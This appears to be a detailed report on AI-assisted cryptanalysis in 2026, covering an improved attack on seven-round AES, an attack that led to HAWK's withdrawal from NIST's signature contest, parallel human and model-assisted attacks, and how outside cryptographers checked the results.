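The new attack needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, the same number as before. Encrypting them already took more work than the attacker's calculations, and the owner of the key would now have to perform about 50,000 times as many encryptions as the attacker. *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, a walkthrough of the paper, estimates that sending this much data at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Anthropic's announcement also gives the data requirement and calls the attack completely impractical.

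*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* objects that "200 to 800 times faster" describes the time column, not the attack as a whole. The objection seems right, because an attacker would benefit from the faster calculation only after getting 2^105 encryptions, which is the harder part.

### A version with balanced costs

Cryptanalysts often compare attacks by the largest of their data, time and memory requirements. By this measure, the main version of the new attack, at 2^105, is worse than the version of the 2013 attack that uses less data, at 2^99.

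Nasr and Carlini therefore describe a second version that needs 2^96.1 plaintexts, 2^96.3 encryptions and 2^96.1 blocks of memory. The largest of these three figures is 2.7 bits lower than the largest for the 2013 attack, a reduction by a factor of about 6.5. Like the 2013 attack, this version has a 63% chance of finding the key.

This version uses 480 tables, which cover the same kinds of difference pattern at different positions in the block. A pair of plaintexts that doesn't fit one table may fit another, so the attacker needs less data. The attacker builds one table at a time, checks the stored fingerprints from the plaintexts against it, and then discards it.

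Building 480 tables is practical only if each entry takes very little computation, so the attacker guesses the key byte that determines the order of the values. Knowing the order, the attacker can use the simple ratios of differences after all and needs to read only 16 of the 255 values. This raises the number of guessed key bytes back to nine, but the work saved on each entry more than makes up for it. Nasr and Carlini calculate that using the 2013 attack's entries in the same 480 tables would give a complexity of 2^99.2, so rearranging the tables would gain nothing without the bridge.

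The 2^96.3 figure is based on the assumption that each byte of a wrong fingerprint matches by chance with probability 1/256. Nasr and Carlini could test this only for combined probabilities down to 2^−62, while the attack relies on 2^−96. A longer fingerprint makes the assumption unnecessary but raises the complexity to 2^96.9, which is still 2.1 bits better than the 2013 result.

### Testing the attack in pieces

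In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) questions how real the speedup is, since an analysis on paper might not lead to a faster program once someone works out every detail. The Hacker News also noted that the released code doesn't carry out the complete seven-round key recovery. Nasr and Carlini tried to address this problem by testing the parts of the attack separately and running the whole attack on a smaller cipher.

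Nasr and Carlini could prove by algebra that a correct guess always matches its entry in the table, apart from the known exceptions, because scaling and shifting the values doesn't change the fingerprint. Showing that wrong guesses rarely match is harder. They tested this on one random key by trying all 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) values of the four guessed bytes in the last round key, and only the correct value produced the right fingerprint. With the 13-byte fingerprint, no wrong value got more than five bytes right.

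They also proved a theorem about false matches in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Suppose the attacker's 255 values are random and the table contains N complete 256-bit records in standard form. The theorem states that the chance of a match is at most N × 2^−200. This rules out a hidden flaw in the conversion to standard form that would make unrelated lists look alike. (*An improved attack on 7-round AES* incorrectly describes the theorem as a check of the bridge formula.)

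The theorem doesn't cover the attack as someone would run it, with a table that stores only 13 bytes of each record. Shortening the records raises the chance of a false match to about 2^−12 per lookup. The theorem also assumes that wrong guesses produce random values, an assumption the 2010 and 2013 attacks relied on too. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge both limits and rely on their experiments for the actual rate of false matches. As Green warns about Lean in general, a computer can check a proof, but a human expert often has to check that the theorem says the right thing.

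The complete test used a miniature seven-round cipher, built like AES but with four six-bit cells instead of 16 bytes. Its key has only 24 bits, so anyone could find it by trying all 16.8 million possibilities. The attack's table has 71 billion entries and takes far more work to build than that, but the test shows that all the steps work together. The program recovered all 50 random keys. It needed 64 times fewer lookups than the 2013 attack, as expected, since the unknown cell has 64 possible values. The time per key fell by a smaller factor, from 680 seconds to 38, because the new fingerprint takes longer to calculate than a multiset.

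Nasr and Carlini also ran the procedure on real seven-round AES-128 with two shortcuts. Instead of building the full table, they built only the entry that should match and added about 17 million decoys. They also used the key to pick a suitable plaintext, which a real attacker could find only by collecting 2^105 encryptions. The program then used only information an attacker would have. It recovered the key in all 50 trials, and none of its 1.66 million lookups gave a false match.

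These trials can't confirm how often suitable pairs occur or how a table with 2^89 entries would behave. The estimated frequency of suitable pairs comes from the 2013 attack, so any error in it would affect both attacks equally.

### Timing the parts

Nasr and Carlini timed the two operations that dominate the attack to see whether the savings hold on a real processor. Producing a table entry took 376 clock cycles, compared with 11,493 for the 2013 method. Testing one guess of the eight key bytes took 649 cycles. The 2013 method took 371,236 because it has to try 256 values of the ninth byte for each guess.

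Multiplying these times by the number of entries and guesses gives about 2^98 cycles for the new attack and 2^106.5 for the 2013 attack, so the new attack is about 360 times faster. When Nasr and Carlini applied their own optimizations to the 2013 attack, the advantage fell to about 115 times, which is probably the best estimate of how much the bridge itself speeds up the attack in practice.

Both ratios are lower than expected from the lookup counts, which would give 830 for the first comparison and 256 for the second. The timed program left out the stored partial decryptions, so a finished version might do somewhat better. The measured totals also include building the table, which takes more than a third of the new attack's time and is not included in the lookup counts.

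The timings address part of Green's objection, because the speedup exists in working code. It is smaller than the most favourable count, though, and nobody has measured it on the complete attack, so the timings exclude moving data in and out of a table far larger than any existing storage system.

The headline figure of 2^89.3 encryptions also depends on how long one encryption is assumed to take. Many modern processors have special instructions for AES and can encrypt a block in about six cycles. Such a processor could perform about 2^95.5 encryptions in the time the new attack takes. Trying every key would still take billions of times longer than the attack.

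### Why ten rounds are unaffected

The new attack reduces the work needed for an existing attack on seven of AES-128's ten rounds but doesn't extend it to eight. With another round at the end, all 16 bytes of the last round key would affect the byte that the attacker compares with the table. An AES-128 key is 16 bytes long, so guessing all of them would take as many attempts as trying every key. The bridge removes a single guess next to the table and can't help with these bytes, which act through a column mix.

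*Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks* (Sun, List and Zhang, August 2026) compares the best key-recovery attacks on shortened AES-128. Its table lists four types of chosen-plaintext attack that reach seven rounds and none that reaches eight. The table includes the 2013 attack but not the new one, which would lower the time but not increase the number of rounds.

Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, suggests that the attack may be less significant than the fact that Mythos Preview found nothing stronger. But the researcher had asked it for a seven-round attack, so the lack of an eight-round attack is only weak evidence that eight rounds would resist one.

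## Disclosure and HAWK's withdrawal, June and July 2026

The attack on seven-round AES required no fixes, but the attack on HAWK meant that the scheme was less secure than its ten designers had claimed. They had known about the attack since June, and they withdrew HAWK from NIST's contest on July 29, 2026, the day after the attack became public.

### From June to July 29

Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and timed the notice on NIST's mailing list to coincide with the release of its own results. It also sent advance copies to partners in the US government and industry and discussed the implications with them. The announcement doesn't name these partners, so it is unclear whether NIST, a government agency, learned of the attack before the notice was posted.

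The designers reviewed the work during those weeks. Straznickas and Weis thank Thomas Pornin and the rest of the HAWK team, particularly for their advice on whom to credit for parts of the attack. Two of the designers, Ducas and Pulles, were well placed to advise on this because they had devised methods that the attack uses. The Hacker News noted that Anthropic's forum post thanked the team for help with verification but did not specify whether they had read the proof, run the program or both.

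Weis posted the attack to the pqc-forum on Tuesday, July 28. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells assessments of cryptographic systems, used the forum thread to reconstruct what happened over the next day. A cryptographer replied within about five hours that the result checked out, and the HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next morning, about 17 hours after the first post. NIST then marked HAWK as withdrawn on its list of candidates. The paper was not posted until August to the preprint archive that cryptographers use, and its abstract still called HAWK a third-round candidate.

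Some news reports could leave readers thinking that HAWK's designers had studied and accepted the attack within a day. Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced its results on Monday and that HAWK's developer withdrew the scheme on Tuesday. The correct days are Tuesday and Wednesday.

The HAWK team had between four and eight weeks to consider the attack, depending on when in June Anthropic contacted them. They withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public, but they had probably decided earlier, because they already gave a verdict on two possible repairs in their short withdrawal notice.

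The contest's deadline may also have contributed to the withdrawal. According to the security company Project Eleven, teams had until August 14 to submit changes for the third round. To repair the scheme, HAWK's team would have needed to produce new parameters, new code and a new security analysis by then, 17 days after the attack became public.

### Why larger keys were no solution

Bos and colleagues write in the notice on HAWK's website that the attack "approximately halves" the block size needed to recover an equivalent key, which matches the figures in the paper. They add that "naive approaches" such as doubling the parameters or using higher-rank modules would make HAWK uncompetitive with other lattice schemes, including those NIST has standardized.

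The length of HAWK's polynomials is a power of two, so the next version up from HAWK-512 is HAWK-1024, which the designers had intended for NIST's highest security category. By the heuristic estimate, attacking HAWK-1024 now takes about 2^146.5 gates. That is less than the 2^150 once claimed for HAWK-512 but about 11 times the 2^143 threshold for the lowest category. The estimate could be off by two or three bits, so HAWK-1024 would only narrowly qualify for the lowest category. To reach the highest category, the team would have to design a larger version.

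The table shows the drawbacks of using HAWK-1024 in place of HAWK-512. The figures come from HAWK's website, and the speeds are for a desktop processor.

| | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key, bytes | 1,024 | 2,440 | 2.4 times |
| Signature, bytes | 555 | 1,221 | 2.2 times |
| Key and signature together, bytes | 1,579 | 3,661 | 2.3 times |
| Clock cycles to generate a key pair | 8.4 million | 43.7 million | 5.2 times |
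| Clock cycles to sign | 85,372 | 180,816 | 2.1 times |
| Clock cycles to verify | 148,224 | 302,861 | 2.0 times |
| Memory to generate a key pair, bytes | 14,336 | 27,648 | 1.9 times |

An ML-DSA-44 key and signature together take 3,732 bytes, so HAWK-1024 would save 71 bytes, or 2%. ML-DSA-44 also targets a slightly higher security category and is already a standard. A Falcon-512 key and signature take only 1,563 bytes.

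HAWK-1024 would keep some advantages over ML-DSA-44 and Falcon. Its signatures are half as long as ML-DSA-44's, which helps when the verifier already has the public key, as a device does when it checks updates from its manufacturer. But Falcon's signatures are even shorter, at 666 bytes. HAWK-1024 would probably sign several times faster than Falcon on chips without floating-point hardware, but ML-DSA doesn't need floating-point arithmetic either. NIST had asked for a large advantage over both schemes, and it would be hard to argue that HAWK-1024 has one. The designers' verdict therefore seems right, at least for a contest entry.

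Qtonic Quantum goes further and argues that HAWK was already marginal before the attack. It cites a forum participant's remark, from the thread about the attack, that HAWK-1024 takes up about as much space as ML-DSA-44. Before the attack, that comparison would have been odd because HAWK-1024 was meant to be much more secure than ML-DSA-44. The natural comparison was with HAWK-512, which took up less than half as much space as ML-DSA-44. NIST's May report, which Saarinen quotes, still cited HAWK's strong performance.

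### Other repairs

The second repair the designers mention is a higher rank. HAWK has rank two because its secret key is a two-by-two table of polynomials, and a scheme of rank three would use a three-by-three table. The attack would not carry over directly, because its shortcut for inverting a table works only for two-by-two tables.

Using rank three would also make the public key larger. A three-by-three table of inner products has six different entries, compared with three in HAWK's two-by-two table. HAWK's public key omits one of the three because the verifier can calculate it from the other two. If a rank-three key also omitted one entry, it would contain five polynomials and be more than twice as long as HAWK's, assuming the polynomials stayed the same length.

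A third option is to change the number system behind the polynomials. On the day of the announcement, *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* listed this and larger keys as possible responses. The designers did not discuss changing the number system in their notice, but their word "naive" leaves open the possibility of cleverer repairs.

In number systems that are not vulnerable to the attack, Straznickas and Weis still expect a weaker attack to lower the block size by about 28%. If HAWK-512 otherwise behaved the same there, its block size would drop from 452 to about 325, and an attack would take 2^95 operations instead of 2^132 by the rule of thumb for lattice problems. Restoring the lost security would take about 40% more dimensions. A key and signature together would then need very roughly 2,300 bytes, considerably less than ML-DSA-44 but more than Falcon-512.

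On size alone, this repair looks better than doubling the parameters, but it would change how signing works. In HAWK's number system, the powers of X are all at right angles to one another, so the hidden lattice is an ordinary grid and the signer can choose each coordinate separately. In the systems that escape the attack, some of the powers meet at other angles, so the designers would need a new signing procedure. HAWK's simple signing was its main attraction over Falcon. The new scheme would also rely on a version of the lattice isomorphism problem that had received even less study.

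The designers could also keep the number system and the rank but hide a different lattice instead of the ordinary grid. Mureau and Pellet-Mary show that this wouldn't fully restore the lost security. The general form of their method applies to any lattice of HAWK's rank over the same number system, and at HAWK-512's size it reduces the problem from 1,024 dimensions to 768. The proof depends on a conjecture from 1886, which a recent preprint confirms for all the sizes HAWK uses. Such a scheme would still be harder to break than HAWK, because the attacker would lose the further halving that Ducas's algorithm provides on a grid, but the designers would give up the grid that makes signing easy.

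### What HAWK's designers concluded

Léo Ducas said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that the HAWK team wanted to explore a new direction in lattice cryptography, in which a scheme hides a very regular lattice instead of relying on random-looking ones. He considers HAWK a success in the sense that entering it in a standards contest got other cryptographers to test the idea seriously.

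He does not consider the scheme completely broken, since people could still use it securely with less efficient parameters. The team had deliberately aimed for the greatest possible efficiency and knew that this was risky. One of the risks was choosing keys too small for the scheme's security proof to cover. "We went one step too far," he said, compared with the standardized methods.

Ducas also said that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. Van Gent and Pulles had worked out how an attacker could use an extra automorphism, and van Gent now thinks that only one modest step was missing. In 2025, however, the two expected such automorphisms to be hard to find.

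Ducas thinks the final step in such work is often easier than finding the direction, because by then researchers know where they want to go. As evidence, he mentioned that a human reached similar results later the same week. He was probably referring to Mureau and Pellet-Mary, whose paper is dated July 30. Their attack is similar in kind to Anthropic's but requires far more computation. Still, it shows that human researchers were close to weakening HAWK on their own, though perhaps not by enough to make its designers withdraw it.

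Ducas was impressed by Claude's contribution but worried that the maintenance of mathematics might get lost. He said that results constantly need to be classified, unified and compared, and that AI can produce new knowledge without having inherited the habit of doing this carefully.

He doesn't plan to abandon the idea behind HAWK. He said that without the pressure of standardization, the researchers can take the time to understand it properly. That may suit the idea better, since entrants in a standardization contest have to choose exact key sizes years before anyone knows how hard the underlying problem is.

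### The comparison with SIKE

Anthropic and *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* both compare HAWK with SIKE, an earlier candidate that also failed late. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE in 2022, in the fourth round of NIST's earlier contest.

SIKE failed much more severely. Castryck and Decru recovered secret keys at the sizes meant for use, and their attack slows so little as keys grow that no practical key size would have been secure. HAWK's designers could have restored its security by increasing its parameters, but withdrew it because the larger version offered too few advantages. SIKE was also a method for agreeing on encryption keys, so anyone who had recorded traffic it protected could have decrypted it later. Breaking a signature scheme like HAWK lets an attacker forge new signatures but doesn't reveal the contents of old messages.

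The causes were more alike. Two parties using SIKE exchanged elliptic curves and the positions of certain extra points, which let both finish the calculation. Castryck and Decru used those points to find the secret, but the general problem of finding an isogeny, a map between two such curves, remained hard. HAWK's designers likewise added structure to make their keys compact, and the attack uses a symmetry of that structure. The lattice isomorphism problem in general remains hard.

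Cryptographers continued to develop isogeny-based schemes after SIKE was broken. One of them, the signature scheme SQIsign, advanced with HAWK to the third round of the current contest.

### What is left in the contest

NIST's public response to the attack was brief. On NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, a page last updated on October 13, 2026, HAWK still appears under lattice-based signatures, with the names of its designers and one sentence stating that they have withdrawn it. The page does not assess the attack or announce a replacement. Eight candidates remain:

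| Family | Candidates | What an attacker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariate | MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA, UOV | Solve many quadratic equations at once |
| MPC-in-the-head | MQOM, SDitH | Solve quadratic equations (MQOM) or decode an error-correcting code (SDitH) |
| Isogeny | SQIsign | Find hidden maps between elliptic curves |
| Symmetric | FAEST | Recover an AES key |

In an MPC-in-the-head scheme, the signer proves knowledge of a secret by simulating a computation shared among several imaginary parties and revealing only some of their data. A FAEST signature also proves knowledge of a secret, in its case an AES key. The new AES attack doesn't threaten FAEST, which uses the cipher with all its rounds. The attack also needs 2^105 encrypted blocks, and a FAEST public key reveals at most a few.

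None of the eight is a lattice scheme. This hardly affects NIST's original aim, which was mainly to find alternatives to structured lattices, but it means the contest will not produce a compact lattice signature that is easier to implement than Falcon. In February, Mattsson had named four other recent lattice schemes with smaller signatures than ML-DSA, including Mitaka and HAETAE. But HAWK was by then the only lattice scheme left in the contest, and the deadline for new entries had passed in 2023.

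When NIST announced the third round in May, it named HAWK and SQIsign as the two candidates whose main challenge would be gaining a better understanding of their fairly new security assumptions. Mattsson quoted this in pqc-forum's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) and inferred that NIST was mainly considering MPC-in-the-head schemes for standardization without a further round. Eleven weeks later HAWK left the contest, leaving SQIsign as the only one of the two still in it. Project Eleven reports that NIST will hold its next standardization conference in the first half of 2027.

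The HAWK team had not published a revised scheme on its website by mid-November. The withdrawal is the latest entry in the site's timeline, and the team has changed the heading above HAWK's security levels to "(initially) Targeted security".

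## Other attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES in the same weeks

Ducas said after the withdrawal that other researchers had already come very close to Anthropic's attack on HAWK. Four other groups released related work between June 25 and July 30, 2026. Three of them attacked HAWK, and the fourth improved the same seven-round AES attack that Mythos Preview improved.

### A polynomial-time claim that lasted five days

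On June 25, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, described an attack that would have been far more damaging than Anthropic's. They estimated that it would take only polynomial time on an ordinary computer, so larger keys would hardly have helped. They did not claim to have broken HAWK, because the estimate depended on four plausible but unproven assumptions that they had not yet tested.

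They started from the known result that an attacker can recover a HAWK key by solving a certain problem in a quaternion algebra. The problem is hard in general, but some cases fit inside a smaller number system where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and an algorithm by Lenstra and Silverberg solves those quickly. The attacker applies a random change of basis to the public key, which gives a new quaternion problem with the same secret, and repeats this until the problem is one of the easy cases.

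Each attempt takes polynomial time, so the total time depends on how many attempts the attacker needs. Nelson and colleagues estimated that about n^3 runs of the Lenstra-Silverberg algorithm would be enough. For HAWK-512 that is around 134 million runs, ignoring constant factors.

Saarinen (2026) tested this in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time* by programming the attack, which nobody had done before. He said in his workshop talk that the language models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had helped him model much of the algorithm in two days, with perhaps a few hundred prompts. The experiments pointed to a mistake in the fourth heuristic.

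That heuristic concerns ideals, which are sets of numbers closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the number system. An attempt can succeed only if the ideal it produces is principal, meaning it consists of all the multiples of a single number. Nelson and colleagues counted about n possible ideals, at least one of them principal, and concluded that the chance of success was about one in n. They left out fractional ideals, which allow denominators and are far more numerous.

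For n = 8, 17 of Saarinen's 2,467 attempts succeeded, or about one in 145. For n = 16, none of 51 did, but even the n = 8 success rate would have produced less than one success on average. The class number, which measures how rare principal ideals are, is better evidence that success becomes rarer as n grows. Its typical value rose from 242 at n = 8 to 87,330 at n = 16, a factor of about 360. HAWK-512 uses n = 512, which is five doublings above n = 16.

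On June 30, Nelson and colleagues added a note to their paper conceding that the attack appeared to take more than polynomial time, and credited Saarinen and another cryptographer, Daniel Apon. The other three heuristics held up in independent experiments. Saarinen's paper followed on July 5, with a computer-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, the attack can't run in polynomial time.

HAWK's designers also responded to Nelson and colleagues, whose public attack didn't work as claimed. In the same month, Anthropic confidentially sent the designers its own attack, which did work, so they may have been examining both at once.

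### An attack produced with GPT-5.6

Hengyi Luo, the first author of the 2024 paper on HAWK's symplectic automorphism, disclosed another attack in the forum thread about Anthropic's result. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced it with minimal human guidance. The preprint describing the attack is anonymous and dated July 17. Luo's name and the model's come from the forum post.

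Anthropic had shared its attack with HAWK's designers by the end of June, so Mythos Preview had found it at least 17 days before the date on Luo's draft. Qtonic Quantum emphasizes that two unrelated teams with different models attacked HAWK eleven days apart, but that is the gap between the date on Luo's draft and Anthropic's publication.

Luo's attack requires solving SVP in dimension 3n/4 + 1, compared with n/2 + 1 for Anthropic's. For HAWK-512, these dimensions are 385 and 257. However, Anthropic's theorem requires an exact shortest vector, while Luo's reduction needs only a vector at most γ times as long as the shortest. Finding such a vector is easier in the same dimension, by an amount that depends on γ, so the difference in difficulty between the two attacks may be smaller than the dimensions alone would indicate.

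*Beyond LWE* (2026) examines which post-quantum schemes would survive a hypothetical quantum algorithm that could find approximately shortest lattice vectors. It notes that such an algorithm would not automatically complete Anthropic's attack on HAWK, which needs exact solutions.

A follow-up preprint extends the geometric idea behind Luo's attack to module-LIP of rank four. If it is correct, it could affect one repair that HAWK's designers considered, which was to use a higher rank. The HAWK team was checking both preprints when Anthropic's attack became public. The team withdrew the scheme the next day and doesn't seem to have published a verdict on either preprint.

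### The same dimension without a language model's attack

Mureau and Pellet-Mary reached dimension 385 as well, in their paper of July 30. Their method shows fairly simply where the saving comes from.

In the quaternion version of the problem, the secret is a quaternion α, and the attacker can compute a lattice whose points have the form αxα⁻¹, where x runs through a known lattice. The map from x to αxα⁻¹ preserves lengths. It also leaves the first of x's four components unchanged, because that component behaves like an ordinary number and can change places with α, so α and α⁻¹ cancel. The attacker can therefore discard that component, which reduces the dimension from 1,024 to 768. Ducas's algorithm then needs to solve SVP in slightly more than half of those 768 dimensions.

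Mureau and Pellet-Mary tested the later part of the attack on a laptop. It took under two seconds for n = 32 and about 20 seconds for n = 64. For n = 128, three of ten runs succeeded, in roughly two hours each, and the other seven stopped with a software error. The program starts from the quaternion lattice instead of a HAWK public key, so it is more a check of the mathematics than a complete attack. Anthropic's program took 8.6 minutes for n = 128, though on a different machine.

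The table compares the work required for HAWK-512.

| Attack | Date | SVP dimension | Solution needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducas's algorithm on the original lattice | 2023 | 513 | Exact |
| Straznickas and Weis, with Mythos Preview | Sent to the designers in June 2026 | 257 | Exact |
| Luo, with GPT-5.6 | Draft of July 17, 2026 | 385 | Approximate |
| Mureau and Pellet-Mary | July 30, 2026 | 385 | Exact |

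Both *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* and Qtonic Quantum present Luo's attack as mathematically separate from Anthropic's. Mureau and Pellet-Mary are less sure and suspect hidden similarities among the three 2026 attacks in the table, which all arrive at grids with spacings of 1 and √2 (Luo's has one additional direction with spacing 2).

The shapes of the grids support this. For HAWK-512, Mureau and Pellet-Mary's grid has 768 dimensions, 513 with spacing 1 and 255 with spacing √2. Anthropic's has 257 with spacing 1 and 255 with spacing √2, so it is the same grid with 256 of the spacing-1 dimensions removed. Straznickas and Weis also get 768 dimensions when they use complex conjugation instead of the sign change.

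### The cross-ratio and the Möbius Bridge

The AES result also had a close counterpart. Bao and colleagues submitted their paper to the cryptographers' preprint archive on July 29, the day after Anthropic's announcement. Both results speed up the same 2013 attack and rely on the fact that the S-box takes reciprocals.

Their tool is the cross-ratio, a number calculated from the differences between four others. For 6, 7, 8 and 9, one version of it is

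(8 − 7)(9 − 6) / ((9 − 8)(7 − 6)) = 3.

The same formula also gives 3 for the reciprocals 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 and 1/9. Adding an unknown key value to all four doesn't change the result, because the differences between them stay the same. An attacker can therefore compare values on the two sides of an S-box without guessing the key byte added after it.

The Möbius Bridge uses the same property. In the earlier example with hidden values 6, 7, 8 and 9, the attacker took reciprocals of differences and calculated (42 − 24)/(24 − 18), which is also 3. That ratio is the cross-ratio above when written in terms of the four hidden values.

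A cross-ratio depends on the order of its four values. The version of Nasr and Carlini's attack with balanced complexities is more similar to the cross-ratio method than their other version, because it guesses the key byte that fixes this order.

Bao and colleagues report that their method saves time and memory in both building and searching the table, but their abstract describes these savings only in general terms. Nasr and Carlini put the search at between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, down from 2^99. The main version of Anthropic's attack makes the search faster but needs twice as many table entries as the 2013 attack.

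The cross-ratio paper is also broader in other ways. In one special case, an attacker can nearly always work out the differences between four S-box inputs from the differences between the outputs. Bao and colleagues use this to tell three-round AES from a random scrambling of blocks with less data. A separate technique does the same for four rounds by following sixteen related plaintexts in groups of four. These results don't threaten full AES either, but other cryptanalysts may reuse the methods.

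The archive's date shows only when the paper arrived. It seems very unlikely that four researchers in China and Singapore developed three techniques and their applications in one day, so they had probably found the main idea before Anthropic's announcement. The announcement may have prompted them to release the paper then.

Cryptographers had discussed the cross-ratio in connection with AES by 2006, twenty years before either attack. Bao and colleagues call it surprising that nobody had examined how useful such properties of the reciprocal could be outside purely algebraic attacks. The 2013 attack had also been public for thirteen years, so specialists had long had access to both ideas.

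### Later improvements

No later paper seems to have improved on either of Anthropic's results by early December. In October, *Beyond LWE* still described the best attack on HAWK as exact SVP in half the dimension. HAWK's withdrawal gave cryptographers less reason to keep attacking it.

The algebraic structure that Straznickas and Weis left unused in their lattice might allow a faster attack. But the known methods for speeding up SVP with such structure rely on multiplications that preserve length, and here only multiplications by 1 and −1 do, so an improvement would probably need a new idea.

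### Whether HAWK would have survived without Mythos Preview

The weaker attacks would probably have been enough to defeat the security claim for HAWK-512. Straznickas and Weis estimate a block size about 28% lower for the 768-dimensional kind of lattice. Interpolating between their gate counts at that block size, and assuming 512 SVP computations, gives a total of very roughly 2^114 gates, far below NIST's threshold of 2^143.

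The same calculation gives about 2^214 gates for HAWK-1024, compared with 2^146.5 under Anthropic's attack. The designers would still have lost their smallest version, but they would have had a stronger case for keeping the larger one in the contest.

Many people were already working on the problem. Mureau and Pellet-Mary cite 14 papers from 2023 to 2026 on attacking HAWK or the lattice isomorphism problem. A related paper, *Dimension-Reducing Algorithms for Quaternion Ideal-SVP* (Ling, Mendelsohn and Porter, 2025), describes ways to find short vectors in certain quaternion lattices by working in lower dimensions. Cong Ling, who also worked on the June attack, wrote on the pqc-forum on July 30 that this potentially reduced HAWK-512 to SVP in a structured 512-dimensional lattice. Solving exact SVP in that dimension takes more work than an attack with the designers' block size of 452, so the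 idea would probably have needed further development to threaten HAWK. The connection to HAWK may also have been easier to see after Anthropic's announcement.

In that post, which Saarinen reproduced in his talk, Ling declared that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis and that his group had been "outpaced by AI" twice. This is fair for HAWK, because Mythos Preview found a stronger attack before the specialists published theirs, and AI tools helped expose the mistake in the June paper within days. It is too strong for cryptanalysis in general. Mureau and Pellet-Mary published two days after Anthropic, and Bao and colleagues published their AES work one day after, though Anthropic had found its HAWK attack weeks earlier and spent much of the time in between checking and disclosing it.

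The coincidences suggest that both problems were within reach, and that Mythos Preview was working at about the level of the specialists closest to solving them. On HAWK it went further than they did, by trying a symmetry that earlier attacks had not used. Luo, Ling, Mureau and Pellet-Mary had all published on HAWK or closely related problems before the summer of 2026. Anthropic's operator had no expertise in lattices, but got a better attack with the model in about 60 hours.

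## What outside cryptographers checked and concluded

Both attacks are correct. A cryptographer outside Anthropic confirmed the HAWK attack within hours of its release, and HAWK's designers had already spent weeks checking it. Confidence in the AES attack depends more on work Anthropic's researchers and their advisers did before publication.

### Who confirmed the attacks

Daniel Apon, director of cryptography at the defence company Anduril Industries, was the first to publicly confirm the HAWK attack. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, he replied on the pqc-forum within hours that he had independently checked the result and found it correct. Qtonic Quantum doesn't name the cryptographer, but puts the reply about five hours after the announcement, on the same evening. The Hacker News at first reported that the thread had no replies, probably because its reporter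 had looked too early.

Neither account of the thread explains whether Apon followed the proof, ran Anthropic's program or wrote his own. Five hours could have been enough for any of these. Anyone with a computer algebra package can easily test the main claim on small keys by constructing the new lattice and looking at its shortest vectors. Apon also knew the subject well, because he had helped find the mistake in the supposed polynomial-time attack on HAWK a month earlier.

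The confirmation from HAWK's designers is stronger evidence, because they know the scheme best and had strong reason to look for an error. They agreed that the attack roughly halves the block size. Mureau and Pellet-Mary's weaker attack also supports the result, since it reaches a closely related lattice by a different route.

When The Hacker News reviewed the release, it found nobody outside Anthropic who had repeated the full HAWK-256 key recovery. Anyone with a large enough server can repeat it. The released program can generate and attack new HAWK-256 keys, so testers don't have to rely on the two public keys Anthropic supplied.

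For AES, Anthropic says it consulted academics to confirm its findings, but it doesn't name them in its announcement. The six outside cryptographers who commented on Nasr and Carlini's draft included several inventors of the earlier attacks, the people most likely to notice a mistake. Still, commenting on a draft is a weaker endorsement than the HAWK team's public statement, and none of the six seems to have published a verdict since.

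The cross-ratio paper by Bao and colleagues provides some independent support. It uses the same property of the S-box to improve the same 2013 attack, which makes an error in the central idea very unlikely. The paper doesn't confirm Nasr and Carlini's exact figures, because the two attacks use the idea differently.

### How much each result matters

Matthew Green wrote the day after the announcement that the two results were very different in quality. He called the HAWK attack "very meaningful" because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard before the attack and now very likely would not. He found the AES attack much less interesting because it speeds up a 13-year-old attack by a modest constant factor and remains wildly impractical. He still considered it real progress and thought other researchers might find its techniques interesting.

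The HAWK attack worried Green because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It came from applying known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, and he expects AI to be especially good at this. He also asked Claude for its opinion, and it called the result "a little embarrassing for the field" because none of the ingredients were exotic.

"Embarrassing" seems too harsh, because the step that completed the attack looks short partly in hindsight. Van Gent and Pulles had the most important ingredient in 2025 and didn't expect anyone to complete the attack easily, and the specialists working on HAWK in the summer of 2026 found only weaker attacks.

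An applied cryptographer who replied to Green's post suggested that the value of a paper in their field is mostly the product of its practical significance and the novelty of its ideas. The HAWK attack has far more practical significance because it removed a candidate from a standards contest, while the AES attack changed nothing for anyone who uses the cipher.

The two attacks are much closer in novelty. Each adds one missing piece to a long line of published work, and *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* points out that much human cryptanalysis proceeds this way. The AES idea arguably ranks higher, since specialists had overlooked it for 13 years and Bao and colleagues evidently thought a closely related idea deserved its own paper. Green's ranking is right about the consequences, but he may undervalue the AES idea as a technique.

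He also thinks models can now understand existing attacks, combine them into new ones and extend them without detailed human help. He called this impressive but "not yet super-intelligent cryptanalysis".

### Why the AES attack was harder to check

Green has been trying out ideas with language models, including an unreleased one, and has received surprising answers to questions that had interested him for years. He warns that models are better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones. So an expert still has to check each result, and how long that takes depends on the kind of claim.

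If a program recovers a key that can sign, that proves the attack works, even if the explanation of how it found the key is wrong in places. When an attack would take too much computation to run, a reader has to check the estimate of that work step by step, asking whether the attacker really has the information each step uses, how often the step runs and how much computation it takes. One wrong factor can change the conclusion, as it did for one of the older AES attacks.

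The contrast between the two papers is less sharp than this suggests, because each one makes several claims:

| Claim | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| The program recovers HAWK-256 keys | Run it on a fresh key and test a signature |
| HAWK-512 reduces to SVP in dimension 257 | Read the proof |
| Attacking HAWK-512 takes at most 2^108 gates | Read the proof and accept a model of how fast SVP algorithms run |
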